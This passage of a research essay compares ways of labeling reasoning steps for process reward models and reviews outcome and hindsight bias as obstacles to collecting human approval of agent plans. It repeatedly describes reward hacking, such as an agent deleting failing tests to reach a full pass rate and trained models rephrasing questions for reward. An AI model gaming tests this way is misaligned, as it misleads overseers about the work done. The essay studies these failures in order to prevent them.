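The wrong equation scores six times as high as the valid substitution, so no cut-off can accept the substitution and reject the equation. A cut-off of 0.1 passes both steps, while a cut-off of 0.5 passes only the wrong one. The label also depends on the completer's skill. A stronger completer might finish the integral seven times out of eight, which would raise the label to 0.875 even though the step hasn't changed.

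Hard labels also depend on chance. If the completer's true chance of finishing the integral is one in eight, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.875⁸ = 0.34, and the valid step gets a 0. More attempts make this less likely, but they also make wrong steps more likely to get a 1. If the completer repairs a certain wrong step one time in ten, that step gets a hard label of 1 with a probability of 34 per cent for *N* = 4, 57 per cent for *N* = 8 and 99.9 per cent for *N* = 64.

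Wang and colleagues observed this problem when they labeled 160 steps from school word problems by hand. With a large completer and *N* = 4, the hard labels were 86 per cent accurate, but accuracy fell as *N* grew, probably because more wrong steps passed. Soft labels came closer to the human ones as *N* increased. Labels were markedly worse when the completer hadn't trained on the problems it was finishing, so they infer that a completer should train on the questions first. That may be good advice for producing labels, but a step's correctness shouldn't depend on the completer's training data.

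Rollout labels are still useful for getting right answers. When Wang and colleagues used their PRM to train a small model, its accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent, while training with an outcome reward model (ORM) raised it to 31.3 per cent. Their PRM was also better at selecting right answers than one trained on PRM800K. They attribute this to having four times as much data and to PRM800K's solutions coming from a different kind of model.

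A rollout label scores a step by the share of continuations from it that succeed, so it depends on results and records neither the step's correctness nor human endorsement of it. If an agent begins an honest repair and two of eight continuations reach a full pass rate, that step scores 0.25, while the plan to delete the tests scores 1. Training on these labels would teach the agent to delete tests. Similarly, hacking returned in the MONA loan task when approval was based on a frozen model's results.

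### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, explicitly reject the view that process rewards should mainly measure correctness. They want a model to reach right answers, and they argue that it may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way. They therefore reward progress:

progress of a step = P(right answer after the step) − P(right answer before it)

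Suppose seven of eight continuations succeeded before the wrong equation and six after it. The equation's progress is then 0.75 − 0.875 = −0.125. If none of eight succeeded before the difficult substitution and one did after it, the substitution's progress is +0.125. Progress ranks these two steps correctly, although their soft labels don't. But a correct restatement of the problem has zero progress, and the plan to delete the tests has high progress if the agent would otherwise rarely reach a full pass rate.

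If one adds up the progress of every step in a finished solution, all the intermediate probabilities cancel:

total progress = result − P(right answer at the start)

Progress labels divide a judgement of the result among the steps. They add up to the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the chance of success at the start. If that chance was 0.5, the labels total 0.5 for every solution with a right answer, whatever steps it contains.

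Setlur and colleagues point out that if progress is estimated from a model's own continuations, standard reinforcement learning makes the same updates as it would with outcome rewards alone. They therefore estimate progress with a different model, the prover, which must be neither too weak nor too strong. A prover strong enough to succeed from any step would give every step a progress of about 0.

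One way to make a prover stronger is to give it *K* attempts and keep a right one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and a checker always recognises a right answer, the prover succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

Suppose a step raises *p* from 0.1 to 0.3. With one attempt, its progress is 0.2. With four attempts, the prover's chance of succeeding at least once rises from 0.34 to 0.76, so the progress is 0.42. With 32 attempts, it rises from 0.97 to almost 1, so the progress is 0.03. In Setlur and colleagues' search experiments, four attempts generally worked best.

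Setlur and colleagues also report a failure that resembles reward hacking. When they rewarded steps for a strong prover's absolute chance of success, the trained models learned only to rephrase the question. This useless step scored well because a strong prover can still solve a rephrased problem. Rewarding progress avoids this failure. Training with both the progress reward and the outcome reward raised test accuracy by more than 7 per cent over training with an ORM, and the model learned about six times faster. But the study measured success by right answers, and its reward for each step includes the expected final result. The method therefore lacks both the short horizon and the labels assigned without seeing results, which together removed the incentive to hack in the MONA experiments.

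### Comparing rollout, model-written and human labels

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained PRMs from the same base model on labels from different sources. A program computed labels from rollouts for 860,000 solutions, and a language model judged the steps of the same solutions. The human labels came from PRM800K.

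The researchers tested whether each PRM could find the first wrong step in solutions from a benchmark called ProcessBench. The score combines *a*, the accuracy on flawed solutions, with *b*, the accuracy on flawless ones:

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

They also had each PRM select one of eight solutions to problems from seven benchmarks and counted the right final answers.

| Source of the labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Right answers selected (%) |
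|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model judge, new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors and used the least data. The PRM trained on rollout labels for the new data was the best at selecting right answers, though the differences were small. A simple majority vote, at 66.2 per cent, did better at this than all four PRMs.

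Zhang and colleagues point out that their selection test, like that of Lightman and colleagues, doesn't account for trace errors. ProcessBench has 521 solutions with trace errors. The PRM trained on human labels found the error in 38.2 per cent of them, averaged over the benchmark's four parts, while the PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data found it in 3.8 per cent. This matters for the safety argument about trace errors because a PRM that misses them can't make them rarer.

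The results also depended heavily on problem difficulty. On school word problems, the rollout labels on the new data gave the best F1, 74.0 against 68.2 for human labels. On Omni-MATH, which has olympiad-level problems, they gave only 19.8, against 44.3 for human labels. The PRM with these rollout labels passed 91.2 per cent of the flawless solutions to the school problems but only 54.4 per cent of those to the olympiad problems. One would expect this if completers often fail on hard problems even after a sound step.

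The rollout labels and the model judge's labels are the most directly comparable because they cover the same solutions. PRM800K contains different problems and solutions, which may explain some of its advantage. ProcessBench's labels are also human judgements of correctness, which favours a PRM trained on similar judgements.

Later papers reach similar conclusions. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) also credits human labels for the strong ProcessBench score of a PRM trained on PRM800K, but it appears to have tested the same PRM as Zhang and colleagues. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports a very low F1 for a PRM trained on automatically generated labels and concludes that process annotations remain particularly important for this benchmark.

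Zhang and colleagues also combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only if the judge and the rollouts agreed on where the error was. About 40 per cent of the solutions remained, and a PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. A PRM trained on a larger dataset filtered this way had an F1 of 73.5 and found 53.9 per cent of the trace errors.

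This filter makes the training data depend on results even if the judge is never shown the right answer. If a wrong step is easy to repair, the judge rejects it but rollouts from it still reach the right answer, so the labels disagree and the filter removes the solution. The filter must remove many trace errors, yet the PRM trained on the remaining data learned to recognise them better than the PRM trained on PRM800K.

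A PRM can also end up evaluating outcomes without its developers noticing. In four public PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the last step, which usually contains the answer, had the lowest score in more than 40 per cent of solutions. Selecting a solution by its lowest step score, or by the product of its step scores, therefore depends heavily on how the PRM scores the answer.

### What a model judge is asked

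Zhang and colleagues gave their model judge a problem and a solution to check, but not the correct answer or a reference solution. They instructed it to check whether each paragraph was "logically and mathematically valid" and to stop at the first error. Before filtering, its verdicts are therefore result-blind step correctness labels, unless the judge had memorised the answer during training. PRM800K and DeepMind's dataset have no such labels, because their human labelers could see the answer.

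*SPARE*, by Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, gives the judge a reference solution to compare with each step. The judge finds the related parts of the problem, the reference and the model's other steps. It then writes an explanation, names the type of error if there is one, and labels the step correct or incorrect. A step can match several reference steps or none, so the judge can accept a valid solution that differs from the reference.

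In one test, Rizvi and colleagues combined a reward model with voting to select among 256 solutions to competition problems. The selected answers were right 32.4 per cent of the time with their PRM and 31.2 per cent with an ORM. Their method used less than half as much text as a tree search that relies on rollouts. They acknowledge that the quality of the labels is limited by the quality of the reference solutions.

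*STEP-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also includes the reference solution in its formula for the judge's verdict. The judge decides whether a step is locally valid and "aligns with proper problem-solving principles", though the step needn't match the reference. Training on these verdicts and on final answers raised a small model's accuracy on 500 competition problems from 53.4 to 63.2 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent for the same method with final answers only. Problem-solving principles concern the choice of method, but they are about doing mathematics well and don't cover whether a person would object to how an agent gets its result.

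### Whose approval a model could give

A developer could write such principles herself. Rizvi and colleagues put their evaluation guidelines in the judge's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task, and add worked examples. The developer could replace these guidelines with her own, such as "Never weaken the checks on the program to raise the pass rate", and include plans she has refused. This principle could lead the judge to reject a rewritten test that always passes, which a fixed rule against deleting tests would not do.

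The judge's verdict would still only predict her approval, and its accuracy would depend on how completely she wrote down what she cares about. If her company's lawyers wrote the principles, the verdict would reflect the company's policy, and she might disagree with it. Where the principles don't cover a case, the verdict reflects whatever the judge learned during training, which perhaps nobody in the company has approved.

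She can test the prediction by judging some plans herself, but overall agreement is a poor measure. If she assesses 1,000 plans and refuses 20 because of a hidden trick, a judge that approves all 1,000 agrees with her 98 per cent of the time and misses every trick. She should separately count how many of her refusals the judge reproduces.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this kind of mistake. It tested 20 language models as judges of agents' steps and found a significant bias towards positive labels. The models also struggled to tell harmless exploration from errors.

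A model judge has a practical advantage over a person because it can assess thousands of proposed actions before an agent carries them out, and a developer can withhold the results from it.

### Later datasets for mathematics, medicine and law

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise to find the earliest error in 3,400 solutions. Errors could be miscalculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications that affect the solution's validity. The experts hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them the reference solutions and answers.

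Three experts had to agree on each label. If they didn't, up to two more joined. The researchers discarded about 30 per cent of the solutions because no three experts agreed. They also discarded solutions that had a wrong answer but in which the experts found no mistake, which made up under 1 per cent. This is sensible quality control, since a wrong answer must come from an error somewhere, but it means the researchers could overrule the experts based on the final answer.

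Among solutions with right answers, the share with errors in the trace was 3.5 per cent for school problems, 18.8 per cent for MATH problems, and 32.2 and 51.8 per cent for the two olympiad-level sets. Lee and Hockenmaier cite the last figure.

Datasets outside mathematics often label steps for correctness too. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), Big-Bench Mistake marks the first logical error in a chain of thought, and MR-Ben extends this to seven domains, including medicine, biology and code. In law, the 2025 study of step-by-step legal reasoning distinguishes false premises from wrong conclusions. A doctor could use such categories to mark a wrong inference about a diagnosis, but not to record that she would have forbidden the agent to search for the patient by name.

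### Later datasets for agents

Labels on agents' actions come closer to endorsement because actions can do harm. Fan and colleagues collected 8,509 labels on 1,000 runs in which agents searched the web, used software tools or dealt with customers. A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is incorrect or harmful. After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated.

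Breaking a policy counts as an error. If the hospital's policy forbids sending names outside the hospital, the agent's search for the patient by name gets −1. Without such a policy, the search would probably get +1, because it was accurate and led to the diagnosis. The label therefore reflects approval of the method only where somebody has written a rule in advance.

The annotators could consult official solutions and labels from three language models. They agreed with each other on 89.1 per cent of steps. The final labels matched each model's in only about 67 to 72 per cent of cases, so the annotators don't seem to have simply copied the models. Wrong steps also appeared in successful runs, where they made up 3.8 to 14.0 per cent of steps, depending on the type of task.

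*CUARewardBench* (2025) covers agents that operate a computer through its screen. It counts a step as correct if the step raises the chance that the run succeeds. People estimate this effect, which Setlur and colleagues compute from continuations. The 346 labels cover only selected steps, because the researchers looked for good actions that weren't obvious choices and bad ones that seemed reasonable. A person judging these steps in advance would often be wrong. If she approves a sensible-looking action that turns out to hinder the task, her endorsement will differ from the dataset's label.

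*CUARewardBench* also checks whether a whole run had harmful side effects, which it defines as unintended changes to the computer's final state that someone would have to correct. This check could catch an agent that deletes tests, but it would miss the doctor's agent, because the harm from sending a name to a search engine happens outside the computer.

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) comes closest to measuring approval. Three annotators labeled each of 2,264 computer actions as aligned or as one of three kinds of misaligned action. Their chance-corrected agreement was high, at 0.84. "Aligned" is closer to "approved" than "correct" is, but the annotators labeled runs that the researchers had already collected and were not asked to decide whether an agent could go ahead. A user might also refuse an action that serves the task.

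Several other datasets are designed to explain or check finished runs. In *CUADebug* (2026), annotators confirm that a run failed and trace the failure to the step that caused it. In *TrajAudit* (2026), experts look for the earliest decisive error in coding agents' runs. They count an error only when an agent settles on a flawed direction, not when it explores several hypotheses, even if some are wrong. Annotators for *HANSEL* (2026) read an agent's final output first, then mark the steps that someone would need in order to verify it. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a test for PRMs that judge tool use, combines single-step errors around runs known to be good with failures from complete runs.

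| Work | Question | Who or what answered | Was the result known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Can continuations from this step reach the right answer? | A completer and an answer check | Label computed from results |
| Setlur and colleagues | How much does the step change the chance of a right answer? | A prover and an answer check | Label computed from results |
| Zhang and colleagues, model judge | Is the step logically and mathematically valid? | A language model | No, but the later filter used results |
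| Rizvi and colleagues | Is the step correct, given the matching parts of the reference? | A language model | Yes, from the reference solution |
| Lin and colleagues | Is the step valid and in line with problem-solving principles? | A language model | Yes, the formula includes the reference solution |
| Zheng and colleagues | Where is the first error? | Experts in mathematics | Yes, from the reference solution |
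| Fan and colleagues | Is the step effective, neutral or harmful for the task? | People with computer science degrees | Yes, from official solutions |
| *CUARewardBench* | Does the step make success more likely? | Human annotators | They labeled finished runs |
| *When Actions Go Off-Task* | Is the action aligned or misaligned? | Three annotators | They labeled runs already collected |
| *CUADebug* | Which step caused the failure? | Members of the research team | Yes, they confirmed the failure first |
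| *TrajAudit* | Where is the earliest decisive error? | Experienced software developers | They diagnosed failed runs |
| *HANSEL* | Does someone need this step to verify the final answer? | Human annotators | Yes, they read the final output first |

None of these datasets contains endorsements given in advance. The model judge in Zhang and colleagues' experiment didn't have the result, but it assessed validity, which is different from a person's endorsement. The human annotators of agents' actions could consider harm or alignment, but they labeled actions that the agents had already taken. Researchers would have to show a person a proposed action and the plan it belongs to before anyone knows the result, and ask whether she understands the method and would allow it.

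## How knowing the result affects a judgement of the method

Asking people to judge a method before anyone knows the result takes planning, and developers already have large collections of labels from people who could see the answer. Those labels could replace advance endorsement if knowing the result did not affect how people judge a method. Psychologists have tested for this effect in judgements of human decisions since the 1970s and have often found it to be large.

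### The same operation after success and after failure

Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out, even though the judge already knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students 15 descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), with a reminder to judge the thinking behind it. The average rating was 0.85 for the version in which the operation succeeded and −0.05 for the version in which the man died.

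Each student rated both versions, which were far apart in the list. Many said they remembered their first rating and repeated it, so the design probably understated the bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, also included the heart case.

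| Study | Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| *Twin-2K-500* | Physician | 1.66 | 0.88 |

In the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, the gap is 1.10 standard deviations for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, both large for a psychology experiment. The gap in *Twin-2K-500* may be stronger evidence than it looks, because the failure version appears to have given the risk of death as 2 per cent instead of 8. People therefore seem to have rated the safer operation lower.

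Telling labelers to disregard the result is unlikely to solve the problem. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students afterwards whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no, but they had still rated successful decisions higher. In the replication, most people thought the outcome should count, and the 44 who said it shouldn't still gave the decision 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure. A developer would first have to convince labelers that the result is irrelevant, and it would probably still influence those who agreed.

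The bias also affects how much people trust a decision-maker. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with a red card winning each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the make-up of the other. The classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red ones, but not after a red card, so the classmate who lost the first draw made the better decision. Yet after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and 1 became less willing, while after two losses 3 became more willing and 12 less. An overseer who gives an agent more freedom after a few lucky results makes the same mistake.

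### Hindsight changes the reasons too

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning what happened, that it was more predictable than it was. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, had people read a short account of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, then estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. People who hadn't been told the outcome gave a British victory 33.8 per cent on average, and people who had been told the British won gave it 57.2 per cent. Across all the stories, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability by 10.8 points, whether or not the report was true. When he asked other people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, the increase was still 9.2 points.

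Participants also rated how relevant each fact in the story had been. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. People who didn't know the outcome rated it 4.28 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read that the British won rated it 5.78. This matters for endorsement in advance, which requires a person to see why a method should work. Someone who knows that it worked will find reasons that seem obvious but that she might not have noticed beforehand.

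The evidence for hindsight bias is less consistent than the evidence for outcome bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's study, with 890 people, and two failed ones. Outcome bias doesn't depend on hindsight bias, because Baron and Hershey told their participants the probabilities and still found that the result changed their ratings.

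### Where knowing the answer helps

Knowing the result can also improve a judgement. The algebra solution that went from 2x − 6 = 8 to 2x = 2 ended with x = 1. A labeler who knows that the answer is 7 knows there is a mistake and will keep looking until she finds it. Someone without the answer might miss the wrong sign. Once the labeler has found the mistake, she can justify her label without the answer, because adding 6 to both sides gives 2x = 14.

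A right answer is weaker evidence about a solution's steps than a wrong one, and how weak depends on the problem. According to the ProcessBench labels, a labeler who checks less carefully when the answer is right would seldom miss an error on school problems, but on the hardest olympiad-level set she would miss errors in about half of the solutions with right answers.

When errors are rare, many of the steps a judge flags can be sound, so knowing that the final answer is right gives her a reason to look again before rejecting a step. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, reports that the best PRM it tested ranked steps well overall, but that three in four of the steps it flagged inside correct answers were fine. Even a fairly good judge can easily get this result. Suppose 1,000 steps from right-answer solutions include 40 wrong ones. A judge who catches 32 of them and wrongly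 flags one in ten of the other 960 will flag 128 steps, and 96 of those, or three in four, will be sound.

Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI had labelers judge the same steps again without the answer. Their datasets therefore can't show how many real errors the answer helped people find, or how many trace errors it led them to overlook.

This defence of showing the answer works when the labeler can repeat her check without using the result, as she can with a line of algebra or a quotation that she compares with its source. She can't do this when she has to decide whether five more years of life are worth an 8 per cent risk of death, because she can only go back to her own weighing of the two, which the result has already influenced. The same is true of forecasts, research plans and most choices an agent makes. A programming task can require both kinds of judgement, since the labeler can check whether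 a function returns the right date but has to weigh whether rewriting the date code was a sensible first step.

Even PRM800K includes some judgements that hindsight could affect, such as whether an approach is an obvious dead end. A labeler who can see that the answer is 7 may find a dead end more obvious than she would have while solving the problem.

### When the result is evidence about the method

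Outcome bias is a mistake only if the judge has all the relevant information the decision-maker had. Baron and Hershey accept that a result can be fair evidence when the decision-maker may have known more. If an agent has read 200 files that its overseer hasn't opened, a good result is some reason to think the agent understood them. Baron and Hershey ruled this out in their experiments by telling participants that nobody had further information, so the size of the bias they found doesn't carry over directly to an overseer who knows less than the agent.

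But a good result isn't always evidence of a good method. Suppose an agent produces 100 plans to raise the pass rate of a test suite. Ninety are honest repairs, of which 30 reach 100 per cent, and ten delete the failing tests, all of which reach 100 per cent. Before seeing the result, the developer should think that any given plan has a 90 per cent chance of being honest. After she sees a pass rate of 100 per cent, the chance falls to

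30 / (30 + 10) = 75 per cent

The more the measured result rewards cheating, the more a high score should make a rater suspect the method. A rater with the ordinary human tendency to think better of a method that worked will instead become less suspicious. Labels given after the result is known are therefore least reliable for plans whose measured result rewards cheating.

### Language models as judges

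Knowing the outcome can affect model judges differently from people. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave current models 90 descriptions of everyday situations and asked how likely a certain outcome was. In one condition, the prompt revealed that the outcome had happened but told the model to set this aside and predict from the situation alone. In the four model configurations that Jhang formally tested for this effect, the estimates were slightly lower than those made without the outcome, whereas people's would have been higher. The models may have overcorrected, though Jhang doesn't identify the cause. Without the instruction to set the outcome aside, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.9 points higher than with it.

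*Lessons from Luck* (2026) found something closer to outcome bias in agents that write lessons for themselves and read them before later runs. When the better of two tools had failed by chance, the agent wrote a lesson about the failure. A fresh session of the same model that read this lesson chose the worse tool for its next run 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when it read an irrelevant note. Both sessions saw the same log, so the lesson itself made the difference. The lesson had this effect only after a reported failure. After a reported success, sessions that read it chose the worse tool in 0.2 per cent of runs.

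Neither experiment had a model rate the same plan after a good result and after a bad one, which would be the direct counterpart of the heart operation. There are signs that the result would affect the rating. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the biases of model judges, where a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and looks only at whether the final result is right.

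Some developers let the result affect the process score on purpose. *PRISM* (2026) scores a solution by its share of good steps, but caps the score below 0.3 if the verifier judges the final answer wrong. The verification prompt in *OPV* (2025) tells the judge to pass a whole solution if its conclusions are right and at least one of its approaches is sound. Both rules make sense for picking right answers, but someone reading the scores later can't tell how much of a score came from the steps. *PRIME* (2026) asks for separate verdicts on the process and the result, but the judge sees the reference answer before giving either, so the result could still affect the process verdict.

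### Hiding the result

Since people can't reliably ignore a result, it is safer to withhold it. Deleting the last line of a solution may not be enough. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) examined medical test cases built from discharge summaries, which hospitals write when a patient leaves. Language models found the diagnosis much more easily from these texts than from reconstructions of what was known when the patient arrived. Whoever wrote the summary already knew the diagnosis and may have chosen the details accordingly. The comparison gives an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because the two kinds of text can also differ in other ways. Still, a specialist asked to approve a doctor's choice of tests should get the admission notes rather than later notes with the diagnosis removed.

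A model judge's training data may include the result. *HindsightBench* (2026) gives the example of a model asked to propose trades as if it were September 2008. The model can draw on what it has read about the following months, and earlier research cited in the paper found that removing company names doesn't fully prevent this. A model judge's labels on old decisions are therefore result-blind only if the model never learned how those decisions turned out. Having it judge new decisions avoids this problem.

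### Approval collected before the result

Process accountability is a partial remedy used in organisations. People must justify how they made a decision but don't have to answer for how it turned out. This might lead a labeler to read a plan more carefully. But if her supervisor learns the result before assessing her reasons, outcome bias will affect his assessment, and she will soon notice that approving plans that fail through bad luck gets her into trouble. Process accountability therefore works as intended only if the supervisor also assesses her reasons without knowing the result.

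Registered Reports, a procedure in scientific publishing, meet this condition. Researchers submit their question and methods to a journal before collecting data. Reviewers can ask for changes, and if the journal is satisfied, it commits to publishing the study whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan. Because there is no result yet, the reviewers can't prefer a study for its exciting findings or treat its result as obvious. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful replication, with 608 people, of a 1977 study in which participants found the results of experiments less surprising once they had seen them. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations.

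Preregistration is a weaker procedure, in which researchers publish their plan in advance but nobody has to approve it. Aiyer and colleagues preregistered their replication of the heart experiment, so readers can check whether the team followed its plan, but the record doesn't contain another person's judgement that the plan was good. Endorsing a method in advance is closer to reviewing a Registered Report, because the reviewers judge the whole method, give reasons and can reject it.

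Software for working with agents can produce similar records as a by-product. Some coding agents can write a plan and wait for the user to approve it before they change any files. If a developer stores the plan with the user's answer, she has a judgement of the method made before its result was known. She would need to keep the approval unchanged even if the plan later failed, and store any later complaint as a separate label.

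Such records also have weaknesses. A user in a hurry may approve a plan without reading it, and an approval given four seconds after a two-page plan appears is probably worthless as endorsement. A user may refuse a plan because she finds the method unacceptable, or only because she prefers another one. The agent may also depart from the plan while working. Asking users briefly why they refused each plan, and asking for approval again whenever the agent changes its method, would make the data much more useful.

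Researchers could also collect approval of Ought's decompositions. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert and colleagues test a procedure for answering questions about research papers and use the results to find and improve the parts that fail. A person could still approve the improved procedure before it runs on a new paper, and her approval would be result-blind for that paper.

### An experiment with four conditions

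Researchers could measure how far existing step labels differ from endorsement in advance by having people judge the same solutions under four conditions:

| | Result hidden | Result shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Is this step correct?** | A | B |
| **Do you see why this method should work, and would you allow it?** | C | D |

Condition B resembles the labeling of PRM800K, and condition C collects endorsement in advance. In all four conditions, people should see the plan and the work up to the step in question, but nothing after it. In A and C, that text must also have been written before the result. Each person should judge a given solution in only one condition, because Baron and Hershey's students remembered their earlier ratings. The second question must allow the answer "I can't tell", which counts as a refusal.

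The solutions should include mathematics, decisions under uncertainty and agents' plans. For the uncertain decisions, researchers can show some people a good result and others a bad one for the same choice. For example, Box A holds the diamond in one version and is empty in the other. Condition C adds a group that doesn't learn the outcome. As Aiyer and colleagues point out, neither experiment on the heart operation had such a group, so nobody knows whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both.

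The simplest measure is how often two people in different conditions disagree, but people also disagree within a condition. Suppose a share *p* of people approve a method with the result hidden, and a share *q* approve it with the result shown. Then

- disagreement between conditions = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)
- average disagreement within conditions = *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)
- excess disagreement = the first minus the second = (*p* − *q*)²

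If 80 per cent approve of opening box A beforehand and 50 per cent approve after seeing that it was empty, two people from different conditions will disagree half the time. Two people from the same condition already disagree 41 per cent of the time on average, so only the remaining 9 points are due to the result. This excess is the square of the change in approval (0.3²). If good results raise approval of some plans by as much as bad results lower it for others, the average approval rate stays the same, but the excess disagreement remains because squaring stops opposite changes from cancelling out.

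| Comparison | What excess disagreement would show |
|---|---|
| A and B | The result changes labels for correctness |
| C and D | The result changes approval of the method |
| A and C | The two questions get different answers even when nobody knows the result |
| B and C | Labels collected as in PRM800K differ from endorsement in advance |

For the comparison between A and B, a panel of experts should establish beforehand which steps are wrong. Otherwise the researchers couldn't tell whether seeing the answer helped people find real errors or made them miss some. The errors should be natural, because planted errors are easier to spot.

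Researchers would need roughly 300 independent judgements per condition for each kind of task to have a good chance of detecting a fall in approval from 80 to 70 per cent, and more if the same people judge many solutions. They should report the comparison between B and C separately for each kind of task, since a small gap on thousands of algebra steps could hide a large one on a few dozen agents' plans. In mathematics, most of the gap would probably come from clumsy methods and errors that the answer helped people find. For the plan to delete the failing tests, a labeler in condition B sees five accurate steps and a pass rate of 100 per cent, while a developer in condition C sees the same steps and must decide whether to let the agent go ahead.
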